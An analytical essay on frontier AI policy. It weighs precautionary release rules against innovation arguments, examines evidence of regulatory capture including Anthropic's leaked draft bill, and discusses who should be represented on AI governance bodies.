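Meta would leave the most to developers. Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release. He argued in a September post that every laboratory already has good reasons to move at a safe pace, because customers will not want agents that disobey them and a company whose model causes harm can face large lawsuits (Zuckerberg, 2026). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same.

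The Muse delay shows that a company can slow down alone. But Zuckerberg's point about customers does not cover misuse, because a criminal who asks Heron to break into a hospital wants an agent that obeys him. Amodei wants to keep lawsuits and add regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that neither is enough alone.

Zuckerberg also has a political reason for resisting central control. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warns against trusting a few institutions with superintelligence. A reviewer who can hold back every model has a lot of power, as the June export controls showed. But if only developers decide, a handful of companies have that power instead.

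### The case against precaution

In February 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. They argued that rules based on hypothetical harms would slow innovation and discourage people from using AI. They said governments should presume new uses of AI are beneficial and deal with problems as they appear.

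OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2, which began the same month, supports them. The company withheld the largest version because it feared misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. Experts at a leading company had worried about misuse that hardly appeared. But their precaution was mild and easy to reverse, so the mistake, if it was one, did little harm.

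Delaying today's models could do far more harm. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a new model would lead to a cure, a two-month delay could cause almost 17,000 deaths. Victims of a bad release could complain to the agency, but these patients could not, because they would never know which model might have saved them. Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

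David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, is one of the best-known current defenders of the innovation argument. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he warned an approval system would "create long queues" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune's writer replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation kills competition, but it doesn't address the point about China, because delaying a restaurant for an inspection doesn't give a foreign competitor a military advantage.

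How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible for a short delay, but the further Chinese companies catch up, the less they have to gain from copying. A one-year delay could use up the whole lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

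Precaution can also entrench large firms. A $5 million test is trivial for a developer with $10 billion in revenue but could take a start-up's whole budget. Legislators often exempt companies below a certain revenue, but Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs. One reason may be that a growing company has to prepare for the rules before its revenue reaches the threshold.

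Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. That is a good reason for suspicion, but Anthropic's version of the waiting period would do little to protect a leader because it covers only models that advance the frontier. A competitor three months behind could keep working at full speed until it caught up. Entrenchment is a bigger worry with mandatory approval, which adds a fixed cost for every company that needs a licence.

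### Harm that cannot be undone and evidence that comes too late

Supporters of precaution reply that a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the downsides of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little, and that people would restart AI development if it turned out to be worth having. She compares refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

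wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees. Recent progress depends on enormous investment, which depends in turn on investors expecting more progress. A pause could frighten them away and make development hard to restart, and the writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The fear of a permanent stop has some basis in history. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about 30 years after 1978, though high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had much to do with it.

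A two-month wait is very unlikely to have that effect. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, so at least some investors can tolerate a short one. The argument is stronger against a pause of many years, which Lifland thinks safety requires. Grace's comparison also understates the harm of a long pause, because patients who die during it cannot benefit when development resumes.

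The other reply is about timing. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology when it is new but cannot yet foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, the technology is hard to change. Rapid progress makes this problem worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

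OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, METR published an investigation in late August, and Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by early December. If Amodei's forecast is right, much more dangerous groups of agents could appear as early as March 2027. He may well be wrong, and he leads a company that benefits from a reputation for caution. But the attack did happen, though the damage was small. If a government waits for a disaster before writing rules, it will have none in force when the disaster happens.

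The evidence is much weaker for some other fears, such as superintelligent AI wiping out humanity. The objection that these harms are speculative is still reasonable, and burdensome measures against them are harder to justify than light ones such as incident reports or a short delay.

### Who judges that a threshold has been crossed

Almost every position on precaution requires somebody to judge what a model can do or how safe it is, and who makes that judgment may matter as much as the default.

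| Position | What someone must judge | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory approval | Whether the model is safe enough to release | A government agency | The model stays off the market |
| Amodei's waiting period | Whether the model is significantly more capable | The developer in Anthropic's voluntary version; unsettled for a law | The wait may never start |
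| Company thresholds | Whether the model has a dangerous capability | The developer | The company decides, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 |
| Disclosure and correction | Whether incidents and test results call for new rules | Legislators and regulators, usually after release | The model stays on sale |
| Meta's position | Whether the model is ready | The developer | The company decides |

A developer that judges its own models can avoid a threshold without lying. If the law requires a waiting period when a model scores 20 points higher on a hacking test than the one before it, the developer could build four versions, each scoring 15 points higher than the last, and gain 60 points without ever having to wait. Comparing each version with the last model that went through a waiting period would prevent this, because the second version would already be 30 points ahead.

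Whoever writes the definitions has a lot of influence before anyone runs a test. In its comments on OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the company had specified the limits on state law in far more detail than the thresholds or how to measure them. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. This is sensible because a hacking test stops being informative once every new model passes it, but an agency should announce the change before it sees the next model's results.

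Government officials with the power to block AI training and releases would make mistakes too. Lifland expects huge problems with giving them that power, but considers it "better than trusting the companies" to weigh the risks to the public against their own gains.

Evaluators and developers will sometimes disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. In such cases, a law could treat the threshold as crossed for a limited time, perhaps 60 days. The developer would have to apply the stricter safeguards while a different team repeated the disputed test. If the developer turned out to be right, it would have lost two months, but it could not have settled the dispute just by preferring its own result.

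## Regulatory capture

Developers can also get lenient treatment by changing a rule before anyone applies it. If Larkspur dislikes the hacking test that Heron has to pass, it can ask officials for a different one. Larkspur may be right, since its engineers know Heron better than anyone in government does. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves a regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public interest. From outside, capture can look much like ordinary lobbying.

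Broad definitions of regulatory capture include ordinary advocacy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as any effect of special interests on what the state does. By that standard, a patients' group that persuades an agency to test Heron more carefully has captured the agency.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture more narrowly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show that the policy is harmful, that industry tried to influence it, and that this influence led to the policy.

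Suppose officials plan to give untrained volunteers 40 hours to break into a copy of a hospital network with Heron's help, but Larkspur prefers a four-hour trial.

- If Larkspur asks for four hours and the officials keep the 40, it has only lobbied.
- Larkspur might show them complete records in which every successful volunteer got in within three hours. If the officials confirm this with other models and shorten the trial, they are relying honestly on industry knowledge.
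- If the officials had already decided on four hours to save money, they simply agree with Larkspur.
- If Larkspur hands over only the records that support four hours, holds back those of volunteers who got in on the second day, and so persuades the officials to shorten the trial, it has captured the rule.

Capture doesn't require a bribe, and the officials may sincerely believe that they chose well.

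Harm to the public is often hard to prove because people disagree about what the public needs. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but a few experts mentioned innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. Someone who cares most about getting new models to hospitals quickly might welcome the four-hour trial even after hearing about the missing records. A fairly neutral benchmark is the decision the same officials, with the same legal duties, would have made if they had seen all the evidence.

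The causal link can be just as hard to establish. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser European rules. In November 2023 the French government, with Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. That looks like capture, and two of the experts raised the case independently. But France already wanted a successful AI company of its own and might have taken the same position without O. The final EU law also kept binding duties for these models, so Mistral did not get everything it wanted.

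Captured rules can be too strict as well as too weak. In George Stigler's 1971 account, established companies welcome regulation such as licensing because it keeps competitors out. Most of the experts worried more about weak AI rules, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

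### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues also asked which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts called each one important.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
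| Academic capture | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical skill or famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring articles and events, and cultivating journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
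| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Experts mentioned another five channels, including job moves between government and industry, in three to six interviews each.

Companies can shape policy by setting the agenda before there is a proposal to lobby against. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies keep attention on the text and images their models produce, which leaves military and police uses out of the discussion. Companies also tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and they publish their own safety policies, which legislators may copy. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with generals who have all the statistics. Wei and colleagues point out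 that a company's own rules can be good, but the danger is that officials never consider any others.

Control of information is more worrying in AI than in most industries because developers hold so much of it. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the people who know. Those people have an interest in the answer. An official who doesn't know that Larkspur kept records from the second day can't ask for them.

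The prospect of an industry job can influence officials before they leave government. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. Someone who tests Heron for the government might hope to join Larkspur at several times her current salary. Hiring officials can also help a company gain access to policymakers. According to Wei and colleagues, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a Microsoft policy executive, and Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though that may have been a coincidence.

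Companies can influence research by funding academics who already agree with them. These academics may all be honest, but with the funding they will publish more and speak at more events. Universities also lack the computing power to study very large models, so researchers who want to work on them often need a company's help and may choose questions the company finds useful.

A shared outlook is harder to trace, because admiration doesn't appear on a disclosure form the way a dinner does. Some officials want to be close to what one interviewee called "the cool tech CEO". Others may come to believe that only people who build AI understand it, and so discount everyone else. The interviewees had few ideas for preventing this.

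### What the studies measured

The interview counts have limits. Wei and colleagues spoke to people in government, universities and civil society in early 2024, and contacted nobody working at a company that develops general-purpose models. They sought a range of views but did not choose people at random. They also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. The counts show what informed people were worried about at the time, but they can't show whether any channel changed a policy.

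In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had gathered while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits.

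How often a pattern appeared depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters stories, and job moves appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to clean up the data, but the low initial agreement suggests that even trained readers find the patterns hard to recognise.

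Many of the patterns are also not capture in the strict sense. They include exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair rules, and breaking existing laws. A company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced a regulator. Another pattern is a government adopting the industry's framing, which it might do because the industry is right. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how these patterns affect regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the count. The study is more useful as a record of the arguments in circulation. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

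One fear is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used public comments to test whether this happens. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments on it. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

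Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses were no more likely than most to cite their own work. About 55% of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, of which 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

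This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research through public comments, but weak evidence that companies lack influence. If Larkspur withheld its records from the second day, its comment would cite very little and look harmless. Larkspur could also make its case in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also could not check whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the proposals they studied have not produced a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency can therefore quote Larkspur at length without changing the rule in its favor.

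None of these three studies shows that industry influence caused an AI policy. The causal evidence for some of the steps comes from other fields. In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. Donating increased access in that experiment, but the study did not measure whether the meetings changed a vote.

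### Lobbying and election spending

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite from the advocacy group Public Citizen. Spending has grown since. In 2025, according to their disclosures to Congress, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

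These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes children's safety and taxes as well as AI. American lobbyists have to report the subjects they worked on and which parts of the government they contacted, but not which officials they met or what they asked for. The records can show that Larkspur's spending doubled in the months before a test became easier, but not that Larkspur asked for an easier test.

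Election spending is larger, and AI companies and their investors support different sides. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups could help elect legislators who sincerely agree with their donors, so a donation followed by a vote the donor wanted does not prove that the money changed the vote.

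Money may also influence legislators before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support like-minded candidates. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may drop a bill without telling anyone why, and spending records would not show this influence.

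### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is a hard case because Anthropic has asked for regulation more insistently than most of its competitors, and AI safety advocates were the most upset by it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Hashim points out that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the department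 could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

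The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). States could keep their child safety and civil rights laws, but Hashim says neither their legislatures nor their courts could suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Under these terms, the department could not block Heron over a likely hospital attack that would kill 30 patients, injure nobody else and cost $600 million, because those harms fall below both thresholds. If the attack would kill 60, the department could go to court, but it would have to make its own case and the judge would have to consider Larkspur's losses. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge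 who had just found an imminent risk of 60 deaths would presumably consider that harm anyway, but it is hard to see how mentioning only Larkspur's losses serves the public.

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, objected to combining weaker state powers with a federal system that could not adapt. Hashim did think some provisions were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, including those on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

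Anthropic first responded that these were "sensible policies" from the framework it had published in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, gave a fuller answer a few days later, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court as protection against abuse, but agreed that it could not be so high that the government would never use the power.

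Cimino also said, correctly, that the damage thresholds came directly from California law. But California uses those figures mainly to define the risks that developers must plan for and report, while the draft would use them to decide when the government may stop a model. Thresholds that are reasonable for planning and reporting may be much too high for deciding when to intervene in an emergency.

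He added that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That appears to conflict with Stanciuc's account, which says the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also observes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

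EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports the account Dario Amodei himself gave on 7 December. He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and his team had gone further than intended by producing a complete document. He said that he had not read it and that its wording on state law was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would take part in the company's lobbying himself in the coming months.

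The draft is not a case of capture, because it has not become policy. But Anthropic clearly tried to influence Congress, since it wrote the text and showed it to legislators. The requests from congressional offices make this look more like ordinary reliance on industry knowledge, but an office takes an obvious risk when it asks a company to draft regulation of itself. Amodei had not read the draft, but this matters little because, if enacted, it would have had the same effects either way.

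Whether the draft would harm the public depends partly on the alternative. It is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It may be better than no federal law, although Calvin's point about court orders casts doubt on that. Anthropic's own statements are a less disputed benchmark. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that any override of state law should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate everything outside the specific safety functions of a federal law. He now agrees that the draft's override went too far, so on this point at least, the draft departed from what Anthropic had told the public it wanted.

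The motive is also unclear. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it can't enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after the Commerce Department forced its best models off the market in June. Protection from an arbitrary official also serves the public, up to a point. The clause about harm to the developer is harder to explain this way, because it would help Anthropic just as much against an honest official.

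An industry draft can become law with few changes. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen a rule on banks' derivatives trading. Two important paragraphs followed the banks' wording almost exactly. Congress passed the provision in December 2014 as part of a spending bill. The evidence that lobbying caused the change is about as clear as such evidence gets, but the harm is disputed. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2010 that the original rule could push this trading into less regulated firms.

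A similar comparison could later be made for Anthropic's draft. If a future bill contained the draft's one-sided instruction to judges, and earlier versions of that bill did not, the wording would be strong evidence of Anthropic's influence. So far Congress has moved in the opposite direction from the draft. None of the three proposals before it in early December would override stronger state laws.

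### Other interests that could capture the rules

Professions threatened by AI could also try to capture regulators, a worry raised by Dean Ball, who designed the private certification scheme with a safe harbour. There is a precedent in North Carolina, where a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, which they did more cheaply. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board could not claim immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervised it. A medical board could similarly forbid hospitals to use AI to read scans and justify the ban as patient safety. The doctors would sometimes be right about the danger, so their safety claims need the same evidence as a developer's.

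The party in power can also divert regulation to its own ends. LawAI criticises the government for using legal powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company, and wants Congress to fix this soon. A high standard of proof would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured developer, but it would also constrain an honest official. This trade-off explains much of the argument over the leaked draft, and people who trust the current administration less will accept a higher standard of proof.

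In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of wanting rules to hurt its rivals, writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to EconoTimes, he has also said that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers.

Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, explains how sincere campaigners can help a company do it. The theory is usually called "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists did so on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they could sell more illegal alcohol. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists. They would persuade legislators that a danger is serious, and industry lobbyists would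 then shape the resulting rules to suit their clients.

The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for Sacks's charge against Anthropic. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The leaked draft also weakens the charge, because critics attacked it for allowing cheap, easy audits, while a company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for expensive, strict ones. Rules on shutting down models support Sacks's case better, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot switch off the copies. That could still be a good reason for caution about such models, even if Anthropic would benefit.

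Accusations of capture can help an industry avoid regulation. In 2021, the sociologist Laura Adler described how claims that taxi regulators were captured helped justify deregulating Boston's ride market. Wei and colleagues warn that companies make such accusations for their own purposes. If regulators are told that every safety rule is a plot by Anthropic, they may end up with no safety rules, which would benefit several of Anthropic's competitors.

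Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge have nearly the opposite worry from Sacks. As Tran and colleagues summarise their view, technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, Larkspur might announce an impressive new way to measure whether Heron refuses dangerous requests and offer to report its score every month. Legislators who might have demanded an outside test could then decide that Larkspur was already dealing with the problem. This could happen even if the measurement were accurate.

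Weak rules seem to be the more immediate danger in the United States. Congress has passed no licensing law that could keep small companies out, but the September accord relies on developers' own promises. Safety research may not have produced these weak rules, since the administration already opposed compulsory licensing and might have preferred a voluntary agreement whatever the research found.

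### Remedies and their costs

An easy first step would be to publish the draft laws that companies write. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to revise the draft's section on state law. A congressional office that receives draft text from a company, a union or an advocacy group could be required to publish it with the sender's name within, say, two weeks. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency would be enough, and companies could respond by making more of their suggestions by phone. But the leak worked because lawyers and evaluators read the draft closely and knew what was wrong with it, and they would have learned much less from a list of meetings.

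Government also needs people who can judge a company's draft without the company's help. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in a 2014 study of American state legislatures that members with less experience and fewer staff were more likely to copy model bills from a business-backed group. Congress has more staff than most state legislatures, but few of them understand frontier AI models. Technology companies have paid for some technical advisers in congressional offices, which provides expertise but also gives the companies another way to influence Congress. Public funding for those advisers would be better, and more money and computers for CAISI would also help.

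Restrictions on job moves have greater drawbacks. The patent study suggests that officials may favour a future employer while they are still in government, so a rule that only stops them from lobbying afterwards comes too late. A rule that officials, like outside evaluators, must wait a year before joining a company whose models they judged would address the problem more directly. It would also make a job that already pays badly less attractive, so the government should apply it only to those who test models or decide on their release.

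In a brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel finds drawbacks to several other ways of learning from industry. Regulatory sandboxes give officials practical experience, but may lead to favours for the companies taking part. Temporary staff exchanges build expertise, but raise the usual worries about people moving between government and industry. An advisory council can bring together different views, but someone has to choose its members. An agency that avoided all of these methods would know too little to regulate, but it can avoid relying on just one company for each fact. If Larkspur says that no volunteer succeeds after three hours, the agency should ask Larkspur's rivals for their records too.

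Having more than one regulator gives some protection against capture. Suppose companies have a 30% chance of weakening any given rule. If a federal law overrides the states, the chance that the public is left with weak protection is 30%. If a state can keep its own rule, and lobbying succeeds or fails there independently, the chance that both rules are weak is 9%. The real figure would be higher, because the same companies lobby in both places with the same arguments. Developers would also have to comply with more than one set of rules, and a state could write a bad one. Even so, a law that overrides the states makes influence over Congress more valuable, so such a law needs to include a stronger federal standard.

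Congress also has to decide how much an agency may change the rules later. The leaked draft would fix them in statute, which gives lobbyists only one big chance to weaken them but prevents officials from fixing mistakes. If the agency can update its tests, companies will lobby it every year, but a fixed list would be worse because tests of a model's hacking ability can become useless within months. To limit private lobbying, the agency could publish the evidence for each change and let outsiders challenge it before the change takes effect.

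Most outsiders will not have time to do that. Wei and colleagues mention public advocates as one safeguard. Most American states have an office that represents electricity consumers when a utility asks to raise its prices, with its own lawyers and experts to question the company's figures. A similar office for AI could have asked Larkspur what happened on the second day of its trials, if it had the legal power to demand the records. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before a law is drafted may be the most important, so the office should take part from the beginning. It would also have to decide whom it represented, since the patients who fear an attack by Heron and the hospital staff who want to use it may ask for different rules.

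## Representation

A public advocate would have to decide whom to speak for, as do the members of any governance body. Every such body lets some people speak or decide for others, and it needs a reason for choosing them. On the nine-member board that might decide whether Larkspur can release Heron, the four developers answer to their companies, the three experts speak for themselves, and only the two officials can claim to represent the public.

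Developers already make choices on the public's behalf. In an interview with Politico, Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, but they would fund it themselves, and no government agency would supervise it.

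### Groups without a seat

A board of developers, experts and officials leaves out at least five groups with a stake in Heron:

- Users, such as hospital security staff who want Heron to find the weak points in their own network.
- Workers, such as nurses who have to keep a ward running when its computers fail.
- People harmed, such as patients whose operations an attack delays.
- Smaller developers and open-source developers (who publish their models for anyone to download and change). They may have to pass a test that Larkspur helped to design.
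- Other countries, whose hospitals a criminal can attack just as easily.

Elected officials have a mandate that a user group lacks, and a seat for an organised group gives its members a second voice on top of their votes. The usual reply, that officials already represent everyone, is therefore partly right. But each voter has one vote to cover taxes, schools, wars and AI, so an election result is very weak evidence of what people want done with Heron, and patients abroad have no vote.

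### Three grounds for a seat

Someone can claim a seat because the decision affects them, because the people it affects chose them, or because they know something useful.

Being affected by a decision is the most intuitive ground for representation and the hardest to apply. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect without knowing the options, which somebody has to choose first. To be safe, one would have to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. Decisions about frontier AI may in fact affect that many people. Being affected is therefore a good reason to be heard, but it can't settle which dozen people should be members of a governance body.

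When the people affected choose a representative, she has a mandate, and they can replace her if she serves them badly. A member's knowledge is a good reason for others on the governance body to listen to him, but not to let him accept a risk for them.

| | Affected? | Chosen by those affected? | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurses' union | Yes, through its members' work | By its members, but not by other nurses or patients | How a ward copes without computers |
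| An AI safety charity | No more than anyone else | No; its trustees choose its leaders | Often a lot about how models behave |
| A foreign government | Yes, through its hospitals, banks and citizens | Yes, if it holds free elections | Its own systems; often little about frontier models |

The union has a strong claim to speak for its members but a weaker one to speak for workers in general, since only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Its claim to speak for patients is weaker still. For example, it might oppose an AI system that watches heart monitors more reliably than tired staff do, because the system would eliminate jobs.

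The charity may know more about Heron than anyone outside Larkspur, but patients did not choose it and cannot dismiss it. It therefore belongs with the experts, unless patients' organisations elect it to speak for them.

Of the three, an elected foreign government has the best claim to a vote, and American proposals offer it the least. At a United Nations summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbadians would bear the loss, and they elected Mottley. A government that jails its opponents could cite the same loss but would lack her mandate.

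The three grounds support different powers. People who are affected should be able to give evidence and get an answer. Experts should give advice and publish it. Votes should mostly go to people chosen by some of those affected. On the Heron board, that would mean the two officials and hardly anyone else.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best real example of developers, experts and officials making rules together, with many other people taking part. The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models broad duties, such as assessing systemic risks, and the Code sets out one way to fulfil them. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it fulfils them another way.

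The AI Office appointed 13 experts to chair four working groups and write the Code. It chose them from independent experts who had expressed interest, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024, including developers, academics, publishers and campaigners. The chairs published three drafts, took comments from the other participants on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The Commission and a board of member states then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

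Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while the other 350 or so organisations joined large online meetings. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half the workshop invitation list, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Only ten preselected people could speak at each online meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The rest could submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they liked, but could react to speakers only with emojis. They could also send written comments, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft.

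The Commission promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants so she could find allies. She didn't get one, so she wrote down names as they appeared on her screen. Nemitz and Oueslati (June 2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few American companies had private meetings with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he knew how it usually worked.

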